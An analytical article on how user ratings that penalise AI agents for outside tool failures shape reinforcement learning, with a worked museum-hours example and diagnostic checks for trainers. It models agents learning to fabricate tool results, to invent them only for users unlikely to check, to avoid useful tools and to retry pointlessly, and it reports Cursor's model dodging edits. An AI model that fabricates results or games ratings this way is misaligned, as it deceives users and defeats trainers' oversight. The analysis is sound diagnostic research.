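# When tool and API failures are rated as the AI agent's fault

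## How a failed tool call becomes a bad rating

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by choosing and making tool calls over several steps. A tool call is a request to outside software, such as a search service, a booking system or a program that runs code, and the reply comes back to the agent as text. An episode is one complete attempt at a user's task, from the request to the final message, including every tool call and result. Companies that offer agents collect user ratings of these episodes. Users give some ratings directly, with a thumbs up or down, and companies infer others from behaviour such as an annoyed follow-up or a rejected edit. Some companies then train the agent on these ratings, which changes its policy, the rule that sets how likely it is to take each possible next action.

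Tools also fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the agent. Suppose a user asks for a museum's opening hours today. The agent sends the museum's name and the date to a lookup service, which does not answer. After thirty seconds, the software that runs the agent ends the call and sends the agent a timeout notice. The agent tells the user it could not find today's hours, and the user presses thumbs down, a rating that does not show whether the agent was at fault. This timeout is an external fault, meaning a tool failure that the agent did not cause and could not reasonably have prevented. If the agent had sent a malformed date, or made up a closing time after the call failed, the failure would have been an agent fault, meaning one that the agent caused or made worse by how it responded.

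### What the agent sees and what the user sees

A tool failure is any call that returns no result, an error or a wrong result. The museum lookup could fail in several ways.

| Failure | What the agent receives | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | A notice, after a wait, that the time limit has passed | A long pause, then an answer without the hours |
| Dead endpoint (nothing runs at the service's address any more) | A connection error, usually at once | A quick apology, or hours from the model's memory |
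| Rate limit (the service refuses further calls for a while) | A refusal, sometimes with a waiting time | An apology, or a pause while the agent tries again |
| Expired credentials | A refusal that asks for a new login | An apology, or a request to log in somewhere |
| Plausible but wrong output | A normal reply with the wrong day's hours | Wrong hours, stated with confidence |

Some products let users open a log of the agent's steps, which would show the timeout. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) describes such raw logs as cumbersome to inspect because they list events in order without relating them to what the user asked for. Most users of the museum assistant will probably judge it by its last message.

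The agent's own view is better but still partial. A timeout notice does not show whether the service is down, slow or waiting for something. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) lists time limits too short for slow tools among the typical causes of timeouts in servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used common interface. A command can also stall because it is waiting for input that nobody will provide. In *RECEIPT*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested such commands and found that closing the program's input, as most agent software does when no terminal is attached, ends the wait. However, 18 of 156 commands then reported success without doing what they were told to do.

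When a tool refuses a call, whether the museum visitor gets an answer can depend on how another company's developer worded the error message. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) surveyed 150 widely used MCP servers. Most of their messages about credentials gave instructions to run a terminal command, change a configuration or open a web page, none of which an agent can do if it can only call the server's tools. In test scenarios with expired credentials, agents recovered 45% of the time when the message gave a terminal command and 84% when it named the login tool. In tests with rate limits, they recovered in 6% of trials when the message only said to wait and in 88% when it named the call to repeat. GPT-6 Astra, the largest model of the newest generation in the tests, stopped in almost every expired-credential trial.

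Plausible but wrong output is the hardest case because there is no error message to read. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent altered requests to live commercial services and compared the replies. One people-search service returned 28,417 records for the job level "vp" and none for "vice_president", with a success code both times. When a company-size range had a hyphen where the service expected a comma, the service dropped the filter and returned 160,884 records, the same number as with no range. The researchers then gave twelve models ordinary tasks on services with such hidden vocabularies. The models noticed the failure in 12% of cases. In 41% they told the user that something did not exist when it did, and in another 12% they invented a figure. The researchers picked these services because their accepted terms were not fully published, so the percentages do not estimate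 how often agents fail in general. Li and Guo also list Monid as an affiliation, and the team used Monid's platform to reach the services, but they released identifiers for every call so that others can check them.

The same kind of failure would occur if a museum service ignored an unfamiliar date format and returned the usual weekday hours on a public holiday. The user might well press thumbs up, then arrive an hour later to find the museum closed.

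### How often tools fail

There seems to be no representative failure rate for the tools that deployed agents call. The available counts come from single vendors, benchmarks and catalogues, and they measure different things.

The highest production figure comes from a vendor's report on its own platform. Aident AI's *What 4,187 Production AI Agent Tool Calls Reveal* reports that 910 calls, or 21.7%, failed over 13 days in August 2026. The daily success rate ranged from 52.2% to 94.5% and was lowest on days with few calls. Of the 910 failures, 131 needed credits, a connected account or the user's approval, and nine were for an action that did not exist. The other 770 are in one category, "action error", which can include network trouble and provider refusals (mostly external faults) as well as bad inputs from the agent. A trainer would want to know how many failures had each cause, but Aident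 AI does not have that breakdown.

Rates are much lower in command-line work. Yang and colleagues found that 81 of 52,953 shell calls in the logs of six professional developers, about 0.15%, hit a time limit. Of those 81, 27 were loops the agent had written to wait for unfinished work. In public runs of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, 0.7% to 6.6% of calls had not returned when the software checked, depending on how it connected the agent to the terminal.

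Agent faults clearly make up a good part of some counts of tool-call errors. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of agents on investment-banking work, found error rates from 2.3% of calls for GPT-5.4 to 12% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If outages caused most of the errors, models in the same environment should have similar rates. The error rate was 0.3% for file operations and 11.0% for commands the model wrote itself.

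Many published tool servers fail when a client tries to connect. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) drew 400 locally run servers at random from the official MCP registry and tried each once, without repairs or credentials. Of these, 48.8% completed the opening exchange of messages, 37.5% failed it, and 13.3% required credentials. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) reports an earlier check of a different catalogue, which connected to 627 of 1,520 servers and found at least one working tool on 416. A company that chooses and maintains its own tools should see a far lower failure rate than a random draw.

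Rate limits are best documented for calls to language models. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, based on data from customers of its monitoring service, reports errors in 5% of model calls in February 2026 and 2% in March. Rate limits accounted for 60% of the errors in February and almost a third in March. A refused model call is not strictly a tool failure, but it can stall the agent's work on the museum question just as completely.

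Small failure rates per call add up over an episode. If each call fails independently with probability p, an episode of n calls has at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 2% per call and ten calls, that is about 18%. In the Terminal-Bench runs, 8.5% of task attempts contained a call that did not return when the rate per call was 0.7%, and 56.1% did when the rate was 6.0%.

Many of these episodes still end well. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) followed Claude Sonnet 4.6 through tasks on ServiceNow, a business software platform, and found similar rates of tool errors in successful and failed tasks, because the agent generally recovered. An agent whose lookup has timed out can sometimes read the museum's own website instead. The misplaced penalty concerns episodes in which the agent had no such alternative, and these are probably much rarer than failed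 calls. However, the ServiceNow comparison does not separate outages from errors that the agent can fix by rewriting its request.

### From the rating to the update

Suppose that the museum episode enters training with a score R of 0, where a thumbs up would have given 1. The training program compares R with a baseline b, the average score of comparable episodes. The difference, A = R − b, is the advantage. The program then changes the model's parameters θ by an amount proportional to

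A × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ)

Here aₜ is the agent's action at step t, hₜ is everything in the episode up to that point, and π(aₜ | hₜ) is the probability the policy gave that action. The gradient ∇ points in the direction that makes the action more likely. A positive advantage A moves the policy in that direction, and a negative one moves it away. In this basic form A has no index t, so the same number multiplies every action in the episode.

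A common way to set the baseline is to let the agent try the same task several times. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a recipe with 256 tasks per round and eight attempts at each, using an algorithm called GRPO that compares the attempts with one another. Suppose the lookup works in six of eight museum attempts, which score 1, and times out in the other two, which score 0. The baseline is their average score, 0.75. The six successes get an advantage of +0.25 and the two timeouts get −0.75 (GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, giving about +0.58 and −1.73). Within a timed-out attempt, the −0.75 applies to the decision to call the lookup service, the correctly filled-in date and the truthful final message.

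If the service had been down for all eight attempts, every score and every advantage would have been 0, and the agent would have learned nothing from the outage. Training on live users rarely has this protection. Each user asks only once, so the baseline has to come from other users' episodes, most of which had no outage.

Trainers could score each step separately, but *UserRL* (2025), a paper on a framework for training agents on feedback from simulated users, found that scoring the whole episode worked better than making fine distinctions between turns.

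Reducing the episode to a number, R, discards the cause of the failure, even though the timeout notice is still in the log and the agent's later actions depend on it. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), which argues for training coding agents on large-scale user feedback, calls the user "the most ideal verifier" because the user cares whether the task is done. That is a fair reason to trust the visitor on whether they got the opening hours, but it doesn't help explain why they didn't get them.

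Automatic scoring can also miss the cause of a failure, even with the whole log available. *AgentLens* (2026) had a judge review how coding agents used their tools, and Kimi K2.6 averaged 0.24. Of 21 reviews, 20 reported badly formed arguments, and 15 described the agent as resending nearly identical broken calls. The cause was a bug in the tool-call parser at OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to models. *TRACE* (2026) describes a detector of user dissatisfaction that puts tool errors and timeouts in the same top-confidence class as a thumbs down, so a timeout can flag a session before the user complains. TRACE passes flagged sessions to another step that looks for the root cause, but a pipeline that turned the flags directly into scores would penalise the agent for outages.

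### Products that train on user signals

The most detailed public account of such training comes from Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent model called Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor puts a version of the model into the live product, collects billions of tokens of user interactions, turns them into reward signals and updates the model's weights. Cursor then checks the new version against a set of tests before releasing it to users. Each cycle takes about five hours.

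Cursor does not publish the full reward, but part of it comes from the model's edits. The post also reports that in a live comparison between versions, edits persisted in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These are measures of improvement, and Jackson and colleagues do not say that the reward includes them. They call the training objective noisy and say that it needs large batches to show progress.

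Large batches help average out rating errors that go in both directions, but not a penalty that falls only on episodes in which the agent called a tool. With a five-hour cycle, an afternoon's outage at one popular service could lower ratings across much of a batch. Jackson and colleagues explain how they score calls that Composer itself broke, a rule it had learned to exploit, but not how they score a valid call to a service that is down.

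*Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) describes an approach similar to Cursor's, training on purchases and on complaints that shoppers make in the conversation. A shopper whose agent could not load the price may leave without buying, and the purchase record will not show why.

### Whom users blame

Whether an external fault lowers the rating depends partly on whom the user holds responsible. The largest recent study of complaints about agents can't show whom users blame, because the researchers decided which faults counted as the agent's. Mittal and colleagues (October 2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts and identified 4,367 that described an agent failing its user. They excluded outages, slowness, quotas and connection trouble, and instructed the classifier to record no failure when it was unclear whether the agent was at fault. Some tool faults may still have been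 included. The most frequent category, with 15.4% of reported failures, is an agent that keeps running without progress, and an agent polling a service that is down would look the same from outside.

Older research on machines and blame is mixed. *Users taking the blame?*, a study of service robots, starts from the well-established self-serving bias, by which people credit themselves for good outcomes and blame something else for bad ones. But *A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures* (Baughan, Mercurio and colleagues, 2023) found that people tended to blame themselves when their request had been ambiguous. The museum question is not ambiguous, so the person who asked it has little reason to blame themselves.

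How human the agent seems also matters, though the findings conflict. Experiments by Brendel, Lichtenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Normality*, generally support the idea that minor errors seem more normal in a humanlike conversational agent, so users search less for a cause and react less negatively. *Owning Mistakes Sincerely* (2022) summarises earlier work in which machines that acted humanlike and autonomous drew more blame. Those machines did better when they accepted fault, while plainly mechanical ones kept a good image by pointing to outside causes. If the museum agent truthfully says "the lookup service is down", some users may therefore hear an excuse and rate it lower than if it had apologised vaguely.

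In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), many users of chatbots built on language models divided responsibility among code, programmers and stakeholders instead of treating "the system" as one thing. A rating button doesn't let users record that division. *Examining user reviews of conversational systems* (2020) analysed reviews of add-ons for Amazon's Alexa and found that many complaints concerned connecting to and managing other devices and services. These complaints appeared on the add-on's page regardless of what had broken.

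No study appears to have directly measured how users rate sessions after a tool failure that the agent didn't cause. The closest evidence comes from *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025), which collected 1,747 rated sessions with software agents. Users rated only about 5% of interactions, and those who did tended to write more messages. The researchers read 20 sessions with low ratings and found repeated concrete failures behind the users' bad mood, including missing dependencies and failed connection checks. Either failure could be caused by a broken environment or by an agent that forgot a step, and the researchers did not separate the two causes. A company that stores tool results with its ratings could make that comparison from its own logs.

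## Estimating what an uncorrected penalty will teach

If an agent's own choices affect its chance of encountering an outage, penalties for outages push it steadily toward different behaviour. Otherwise, the penalties average out over many episodes and only slow training down.

The score of an episode can be split into two parts:

R = R₀ − L × F

R₀ is the rating the user would have given if every tool had worked. F is 1 if an external fault occurred and 0 otherwise, and L is how much a fault lowers the rating.

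### Failures that the agent's choices do not affect

Suppose the museum app shows a map beside every answer, and the map service fails in 10% of episodes. The app, not the agent, loads the map, so the map fails equally often whether the agent calls the opening-hours lookup or answers from memory. Some users press thumbs down because of the blank map.

At each time step, the failure adds −L × F × ∇ log π(a | h) to the update, omitting the index t. If L is the same for every action, we can derive the average of this term in three steps.

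1. F has the same average, f, for every action. The average contribution is therefore −L × f × Σₐ π(a | h) ∇ log π(a | h).
2. Since ∇ log π = ∇π / π, each product π ∇ log π is simply ∇π.
3. The probabilities of all the actions add up to 1, and the gradient of a constant is 0, so Σₐ ∇π = ∇ Σₐ π = ∇1 = 0.

On average, then, the blank maps neither encourage nor discourage the lookup. OpenAI's *Part 3*, an introduction to policy optimization, derives the same identity and uses it to show that subtracting a baseline doesn't change the expected update. It also points out that terms with a mean of zero still add noise, so a trainer needs more episodes for an accurate update. If F is independent of R₀, the blank maps add L² × f × (1 − f) to the variance of the score. Quadrupling the batch size halves the typical size of the resulting error.

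Noise of this kind can still impair learning. Mao, Bojja Venkatakrishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments*, trained a program to send incoming jobs to one of two servers. Any choice looked bad during a burst of large jobs and good during a quiet spell. With an ordinary baseline, the program had trouble learning the best policy, which is to pick the shorter queue. A baseline that took into account which jobs had arrived reduced the variance of the gradient by a factor of 50 and raised the reward in testing by 33%.

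### Failures that only a call can meet

The lookup service differs from the map because an agent that never calls it never sees it time out. The agent calls the lookup with probability p and answers from memory with probability 1 − p. A single parameter z, the log-odds of calling, sets p. The gradient of log π with respect to z is 1 − p when the agent calls and −p when it answers from memory.

With probability p the agent calls, and a fraction f of those calls fail. This contributes p × f × (−L) × (1 − p) on average. With probability 1 − p the agent answers from memory, F is 0, and the failure term contributes nothing. The total is

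−p(1 − p) × L × f

so the update pushes against calling in proportion to L × f. Neither a larger batch nor a better baseline removes this push. Even a baseline like Mao and colleagues', which could take into account whether the service was up, leaves the expected update as it was.

The same calculation for the whole score gives p(1 − p) times the difference between the mean score for calling the tool and the mean score for answering from memory. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) derives this form for GRPO, which also divides by the standard deviation. That division changes the size of the push but not its direction.

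### When avoiding the tool pays

A trainer needs the mean rating for each outcome to tell whether the push is strong enough to change behaviour. The ratings below, on a scale from 0 to 1, are made up for illustration.

| Outcome for the museum question | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| The lookup works and the agent gives today's hours | 0.8 |
| The agent answers from memory without calling | 0.6 |
| The lookup fails and the agent reports only that | 0.1 |
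| The lookup fails, and the agent says so and adds hours from memory, labelled as such | 0.5 |
| The lookup fails, the agent invents a result, and the user does not notice | 0.8 |
| The lookup fails, the agent invents a result, and the user notices | 0 |

An agent that calls the lookup and gives a bare report after each failure has a mean rating of 0.8 × (1 − f) + 0.1 × f, or 0.8 − 0.7f, so L is 0.7 here. Answering from memory is rated 0.6, which is higher once f exceeds 0.2/0.7, or about 29%. Above that failure rate, the ratings reward tool avoidance, which means answering without a tool when calling it would have served the user better.

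The threshold matches a boundary that Rad and colleagues found for graders that make mistakes. They define J as the rate at which a grader approves good answers minus the rate at which it approves bad ones. If users give only thumbs up or down, and calling is the good action, J in the museum example is 0.2 − 0.7f, which is zero at the same 29%. They trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, to write Python code and added artificial errors to the grading. Accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. In their theory, errors that leave J positive mainly slow learning.

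*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) disputes the wider claim that this kind of training tolerates noise. It argues that one result supporting the claim came from a noisy dataset with correct answers mixed in, and that another assumed random errors, although the checkers used in practice are usually deterministic. Outages aren't independent random errors either, since they hit many episodes in a row. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) uses one error rate for right answers and another for wrong ones, and assumes that neither rate varies with the question or the answer. Tool failures don't fit this assumption, because two equally correct answers about the museum have different chances of a penalty if only one of them came from a tool call.

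Most of the failure rates in the previous section are below the 29% threshold. Even Aident AI's rate of 21.7% is below it, although the rate on its worst day was almost 48%. The comparison is rough because these rates include failures the agent caused, and the ratings are invented. Still, it suggests that avoidance is more likely to be a problem with particular tools, or during outages, than with tools in general.

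An outage can have a lasting effect on the agent even if the service is reliable over the year. Suppose every lookup fails during one training cycle. Calling the tool then earns 0.1 and answering from memory earns 0.6, a difference of −0.5. In an ordinary cycle with 2% failures, the difference is +0.186. As long as p(1 − p) changes little, undoing the outage's effect takes about 2.7 ordinary cycles. With five-hour cycles like Cursor's, users have an agent that is less likely to make the lookup than it was before the outage for more than 13 hours.

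The threshold also depends on the question. If answers from memory score m, calling the tool scores lower than answering from memory once the failure rate f exceeds (0.8 − m)/0.7. For a famous museum with well-known hours, m might be 0.75, so a failure rate above 7% would be enough to favor answering from memory. Users often rate such an answer before they can check it, so a confident answer with last year's hours may also score well. Some tasks are impossible without tools. If answers from memory score only 0.1, avoiding the tool never scores higher, whatever the failure rate. Failures can still slow learning, as Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* when they made 10% of calls fail.

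In effect, the uncorrected penalty subtracts an average of L × f from the agent's reward for each call, or 0.07 when 10% of calls fail. Some researchers deliberately penalize every call to stop agents from using tools they don't need. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, warn that a uniform penalty can suppress useful calls on hard questions, because it treats them the same as easy questions the model could answer alone. The penalty from tool failures has the same defect, and the trainer has not chosen its size.

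### After the call has failed

Once the lookup has timed out, the agent can either report the failure or fabricate, presenting an invented result as if the tool had returned it. If users notice a fraction d of fabrications, fabricating earns 0.8 × (1 − d) on average. This is more than the 0.1 for only reporting the failure when d is below 87.5%.

The threshold is so high because the bare report already scores close to the bottom of the scale. An invented answer scores only 0.1 lower than the report if it is caught, but 0.7 higher if it is believed. Users of the museum assistant would have to catch seven of every eight invented closing times before rating the answer to make the two options equal, and many would discover the error only when they arrived at the museum.

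The failure rate f affects how quickly the agent learns but not this threshold, since the agent faces the choice only after a failure. At a failure rate of 2%, the agent has a failure to cover up on only one call in 50, but the ratings favour fabrication each time. If users notice 30% of fabrications, fabricating earns 0.56, which is 0.46 more than the bare report earns. The same ratings favour calling the tool over answering from memory. Training could therefore produce an agent that calls its tools reliably and invents results when they fail.

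A more useful honest answer lowers the threshold considerably. If the agent says the lookup failed and adds the hours it remembers, labelled as unchecked, it scores 0.5. Fabrication then scores higher on average only if users notice it less than 37.5% of the time. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) derives a comparable threshold for how suspicious a rater must be before an agent stops benefiting from hiding an error.

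The agent can also call the lookup again. A successful retry raises the rating from 0.1 to 0.8, so if retries succeed with probability q, the average gain is 0.7q. Retrying improves the expected rating when this gain is larger than the rating lost to the extra delay. If the delay lowers the rating by 0.01, the agent should expect a higher rating from retrying whenever the chance of success is above 1.4%.

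This makes it difficult to teach an agent when to stop. A retry is pointless when nothing suggests that the call will now succeed, and a timeout notice gives the agent little information about whether it will. Suppose that 20% of failures are temporary, with a 50% chance of success at each retry, and the other 80% are permanent. The first retry then has a 10% chance of success. Each failed retry makes a permanent failure more likely, so the chances for the second, third and fourth are about 5.6%, 2.9% and 1.5%. With a penalty of 0.01 per retry, the first four are worth making, but the fifth, at 0.8%, is not. When the failure is permanent, the ratings would therefore encourage four useless calls.

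With a thirty-second timeout, four retries add two minutes, and a user waiting for opening hours would probably mind that delay more than this figure implies. If the harm from delay is set at 0.05 per retry, the threshold is 7.1%, and only the first retry is worthwhile. This harm is worth measuring for each product, since it may be close to zero for an agent that works overnight.

### How the lessons affect one another

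The agent's response to a failure also affects whether it should call the tool at all. If that response earns v on average, calling the tool earns 0.8 × (1 − f) + v × f, and answering from memory earns more once f exceeds 0.2/(0.8 − v). A retry is worth the delay when q exceeds 0.01/(0.8 − v).

| Response to a failed lookup | Mean rating, v | Memory beats calling when f exceeds | A retry pays when its chance exceeds |
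|---|---|---|---|
| Bare report | 0.10 | 29% | 1.4% |
| Report with a labelled answer from memory | 0.50 | 67% | 3.3% |
| Fabrication that 30% of users notice | 0.56 | 83% | 4.2% |

An agent that fabricates has little reason to avoid an unreliable tool, and less reason to retry, because a failure lowers its rating by only 0.24 instead of 0.7. A trainer who tracks only how often the agent calls and retries its tools could mistake it for the best behaved of the three. With a 10% failure rate, its average rating is also higher, at 0.776 compared with 0.73 for an agent that gives bare reports.

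Correcting one behaviour can bring out another. Suppose the lookup fails 40% of the time and the agent has learned to fabricate results when it does. Calling the lookup scores 0.704 and answering from memory scores 0.6, so the agent keeps calling. The trainer then stops the fabrication without changing the ratings. If the agent falls back on bare failure reports, calling scores only 0.52, and further training teaches it to avoid the lookup. If it instead gives labelled answers from memory when the lookup fails, calling scores 0.68 and the agent still has reason to call. But a labelled answer scores lower than a fabrication that 30% of users notice, so training on the ratings alone would push the agent back toward fabrication.

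### What the model leaves out

These calculations assume that the agent regularly tries every option, but it may not. Chen and colleagues found that existing training methods very rarely produced attempts without a tool call, so to make the comparison possible they forced at least two of every 16 attempts at a question to do without tools. An agent that always calls the lookup may never find out that answering from memory scores better, even when the lookup fails 40% of the time. Rad and colleagues show that training of this kind cannot teach an action that starts with a probability of zero. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic grading, notes that it is common for all the attempts in a group to get the same reward, in which case the agent learns nothing from them.

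Limited exploration can also make avoidance hard to reverse. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the agent calls the service half the time and about 0.01 when it calls it 1% of the time. After a long outage, an agent that has almost stopped calling the service would relearn about 25 times more slowly than one that still calls it half the time, even if the service works perfectly again.

Researchers who study human learning call this asymmetry the hot stove effect. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) gives the example of a learner who tries an option whose results average zero. The learner tries it twice, then ten more times if those results were positive on average, but only once more if they were negative. The learner's final estimate is −0.141 on average when the results have a standard deviation of 1, and −0.705 when it is 5. The bias arises because a learner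 with bad early results collects too little evidence to correct the estimate, and it disappears with enough further trials.

The choice of algorithm also matters. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) tested natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales each update, on a choice between two options with fixed rewards of 1 and 0. With the baseline fixed at −1, 5%, 14% or 22% of runs settled on the worse option, depending on the step size, because the low baseline reinforced whichever option the program happened to try first. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) reports that the plain policy gradient almost surely reaches the best policy in the simple problems it analyses, while natural variants can fail. This is somewhat reassuring about the basic update in the museum example, but the result describes the long run, and an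 agent in a live product serves users in the meantime.

The estimate also omits earlier honesty training. A model that has learned not to invent results may fabricate after only one in 10,000 failures. If 2% of lookups fail, that is one episode in 500,000, so the ratings have very few fabrications to reinforce, though a popular product would still produce some. Many training programs also subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Chen and colleagues' objective includes one, while Wu and colleagues removed it to encourage exploration. With this penalty, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of each choice by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in mean rating between that choice and the alternative, and β is the strength of the penalty. If an agent starts by calling the tool 90% of the time, with 40% failures and β = 0.1, the gap is −0.08 and calling falls to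 about 80%, rather than drifting toward zero as it would without the penalty.

Averages also hide differences among users. Suppose that half of them notice 90% of fabrications and the other half notice 10%. The average is 50%, which is above the 37.5% threshold, so the labelled answer from memory earns more than fabrication overall. With the less careful half, however, fabrication earns 0.72, well above the labelled answer's 0.5. If the agent can tell from the conversation who is likely to check, the ratings reward it for inventing results only for users who probably won't. A trainer would need notice rates for separate groups of users to predict this.

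Finally, calling a tool less often is sometimes right. Chen and colleagues describe a small model that, after training with tools, ran Python or a search for elementary arithmetic and simple general knowledge. Their method cut tool calls by 18% to 25% compared with GRPO, and average performance improved. A lookup that fails 40% of the time after a thirty-second wait may also serve the museum visitor worse than a good answer from memory. Avoiding the tool when it fails more than 29% of the time is then the correct lesson, provided the failure rate in training matches the one users will face and the 0.6 for memory reflects correct hours. If the failures came from an outage that has ended, or the 0.6 includes wrong hours that users had not yet discovered, the agent has learned to avoid a tool it should be using.

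## Checking for tool avoidance and pointless retries

The clearest sign of tool avoidance is a drop in tool calls per episode after training, but calls can also drop for good reasons. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, trained a model to answer questions by searching and reading the web. When they added harder questions to the training data, the model made fewer search calls but searched for many more items, because it learned to put several queries into one call. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained a small model in BabyAI, a simulated grid world. Its average number of turns per task fell from 10.76 to 4.19 while its score rose from 61.6 to 87.3. Either model could have seemed to be avoiding useful actions if judged only by its number of calls or turns.

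### Recognising avoidance in logs

A fixed set of test questions removes some of this ambiguity. The trainer gives each new version of the museum agent the same questions, with every tool working, and counts how many it looks up. The set could include questions about ordinary weekday hours at famous museums, which the model can probably answer correctly without a lookup, and about this year's holiday hours at small museums, which it probably can't. An agent that has become more efficient will mainly skip lookups for the famous museums. If it also starts skipping them for the holiday hours, it has probably learned to avoid the tool.

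Reading a sample of episodes in which the agent made no tool call is slower but gives more detail. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) describes such an audit for a model that can crop and zoom into images. The researchers collected 370 questions that the model got wrong both with and without access to the tool. In 271 of these, the model had not used the tool when it was available. Two of the researchers read 100 of the 271 and judged that the model should have called the tool in 82.

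The audit covered only stubborn failures, so 82% is not an estimate of how often the model misses a useful call in general. Cropping an image doesn't depend on an outside service, so outages probably didn't cause these missed calls. An audit of the museum agent should also include episodes with good ratings, since some of these will contain wrong hours.

Skipped calls are easier to judge when the trainer knows what the tool would have returned. If a tool only reads information, the software can make the skipped call in the background and store the result next to the agent's answer. It might do this for 1,000 questions about museum hours that the agent answered from memory. If the lookup works 980 times and shows that the agent was wrong 200 times, a fifth of the visitors got wrong hours that a call would have corrected. If the lookup fails 400 times and its result differs from the agent's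 answer in only ten of the other 600 cases, skipping it is sensible.

Timing helps identify why an agent avoids a tool. The agent usually can't tell that a service is down until a call fails, and then it makes sense to use another source for the rest of the episode. If the agent still doesn't try calling it in new episodes days after the service has recovered, training is a likely cause. The trainer can check by running the agent's pre-outage version on the same requests. If the old version makes the call and the new one doesn't, a change in what users ask can't explain the difference.

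### Training with tools that fail at random

Wu and colleagues ran a controlled experiment on how unreliable tools affect training. They used TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which an agent plans trips with six tools that search a local database for flights, distances, restaurants and similar information. They trained models with 3 billion parameters and gave each tool call a fixed chance, ranging from 0% to 10% across models, of returning a message that the tool was unavailable. They then tested the models on 1,000 other requests with tools that always worked.

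Success on the test changed little at injected failure rates up to 5% but fell clearly at 10%, where training was also slower and less stable. Without injected failures, this model and reward produced fully valid plans for 48.2% of the requests. Wu and colleagues explain the drop at 10% by saying that when too many attempts fail, the agent has few good plans to learn from. The example episodes they used to prepare the model averaged 9.2 tool calls. At that length, about 38% of episodes would contain at least one failure if 5% of calls failed, and about 62% would if 10% failed.

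The explanation is plausible, but the results don't rule out tool avoidance. Neither the main text nor the appendix gives the number of tool calls at each failure rate, and a model that had stopped making some lookups would also have scored lower on the test.

However, an agent that avoided the tools and planned a trip from memory would almost never have passed in this environment. The reward was computed automatically, without user ratings, and its rules counted any detail from outside the database as invented.

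Retrying a failed call, in contrast, worked at least 90% of the time because each failure was a separate random draw, even though the error message suggested that the tool was gone. The agent could make up to 60 calls and no user was waiting, so an extra call had little downside. But real outages last for a while, which makes an immediate retry less useful, and the museum agent can give a believable answer without its lookup. The experiment shows that failing tools can damage training, but it is therefore a poor test of whether they make agents avoid tools.

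### Cursor's deferred edits

Jackson and colleagues found the closest parallel from real users, though it did not involve a broken tool. Composer, Cursor's coding model, had learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it had not written. They write that the rate of edits falls "precipitously" without a correction. They noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate.

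Editing corresponds to calling the lookup in the museum example, and asking a question corresponds to answering from memory. In both cases, the agent can avoid a penalty by not taking the action that risks one. Jackson and colleagues do want Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never began to favour editing again, however much Composer shifted from editing to asking questions.

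This is good evidence that an agent trained on user signals can learn to avoid a useful action. It is weaker evidence of how large the effect would be for outages. A bad edit is at least partly Composer's fault, so penalizing it can also teach Composer to edit better, while penalizing an outage has no such benefit. But outages may affect only a small share of calls. It is useful for trainers to know that the rate of edits revealed the problem. Average reward might not have done so, since the model was earning it in a way Cursor did not want.

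### Other causes of changes in tool use

In *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), reinforcement learning on a mathematical puzzle raised the average number of working tool calls from below one per attempt to about one, and accuracy also improved. Reinforcement learning therefore does not suppress tool use by itself, so a fall in calls on tasks where the tool helps needs another explanation.

An agent's tool habits may come from how it was rewarded in training. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared several ways of training a model to use image tools. A model rewarded only for correct answers stayed near one call per question. Another model first learned to use the tools under direct supervision and then made three to five calls per question, even in a later stage with no bonus for calling. Such habits can evidently outlast the rewards that produced them,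 so it makes sense to keep checking an agent after an outage has ended. In another of the paper's tests, rewarding tool use whether or not it helped with the answer produced many redundant calls. A trainer who tries to fix tool avoidance with a bonus for every call could get the same result.

Penalties for bad calls have clearer effects when they target agent faults. In *MENTOR* (2025), models trained with a reward component for valid calls soon made almost no invalid ones, while error rates stayed unstable in models trained without it. The share of invalid calls can fall because the agent writes better calls or because it attempts only easy ones, so a trainer should plot the total number of calls alongside that share.

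*ToolSciVer* (2026) used graded penalties for malformed calls, failed executions, repeated errors and improper endings after an error. Training ran more smoothly than with a coarser penalty. If a trainer used this scheme with live services, an outage could count as a failed execution, and the agent would still be penalized for a failure it didn't cause.

### Telling a useful retry from a pointless one

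The easiest retry to find in a log is a call that exactly repeats an earlier failed call. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) also counts repeats after parsing each call and sorting its named arguments, which catches calls with the same arguments in a different order. Neither method finds calls with slightly altered arguments, which can be just as pointless.

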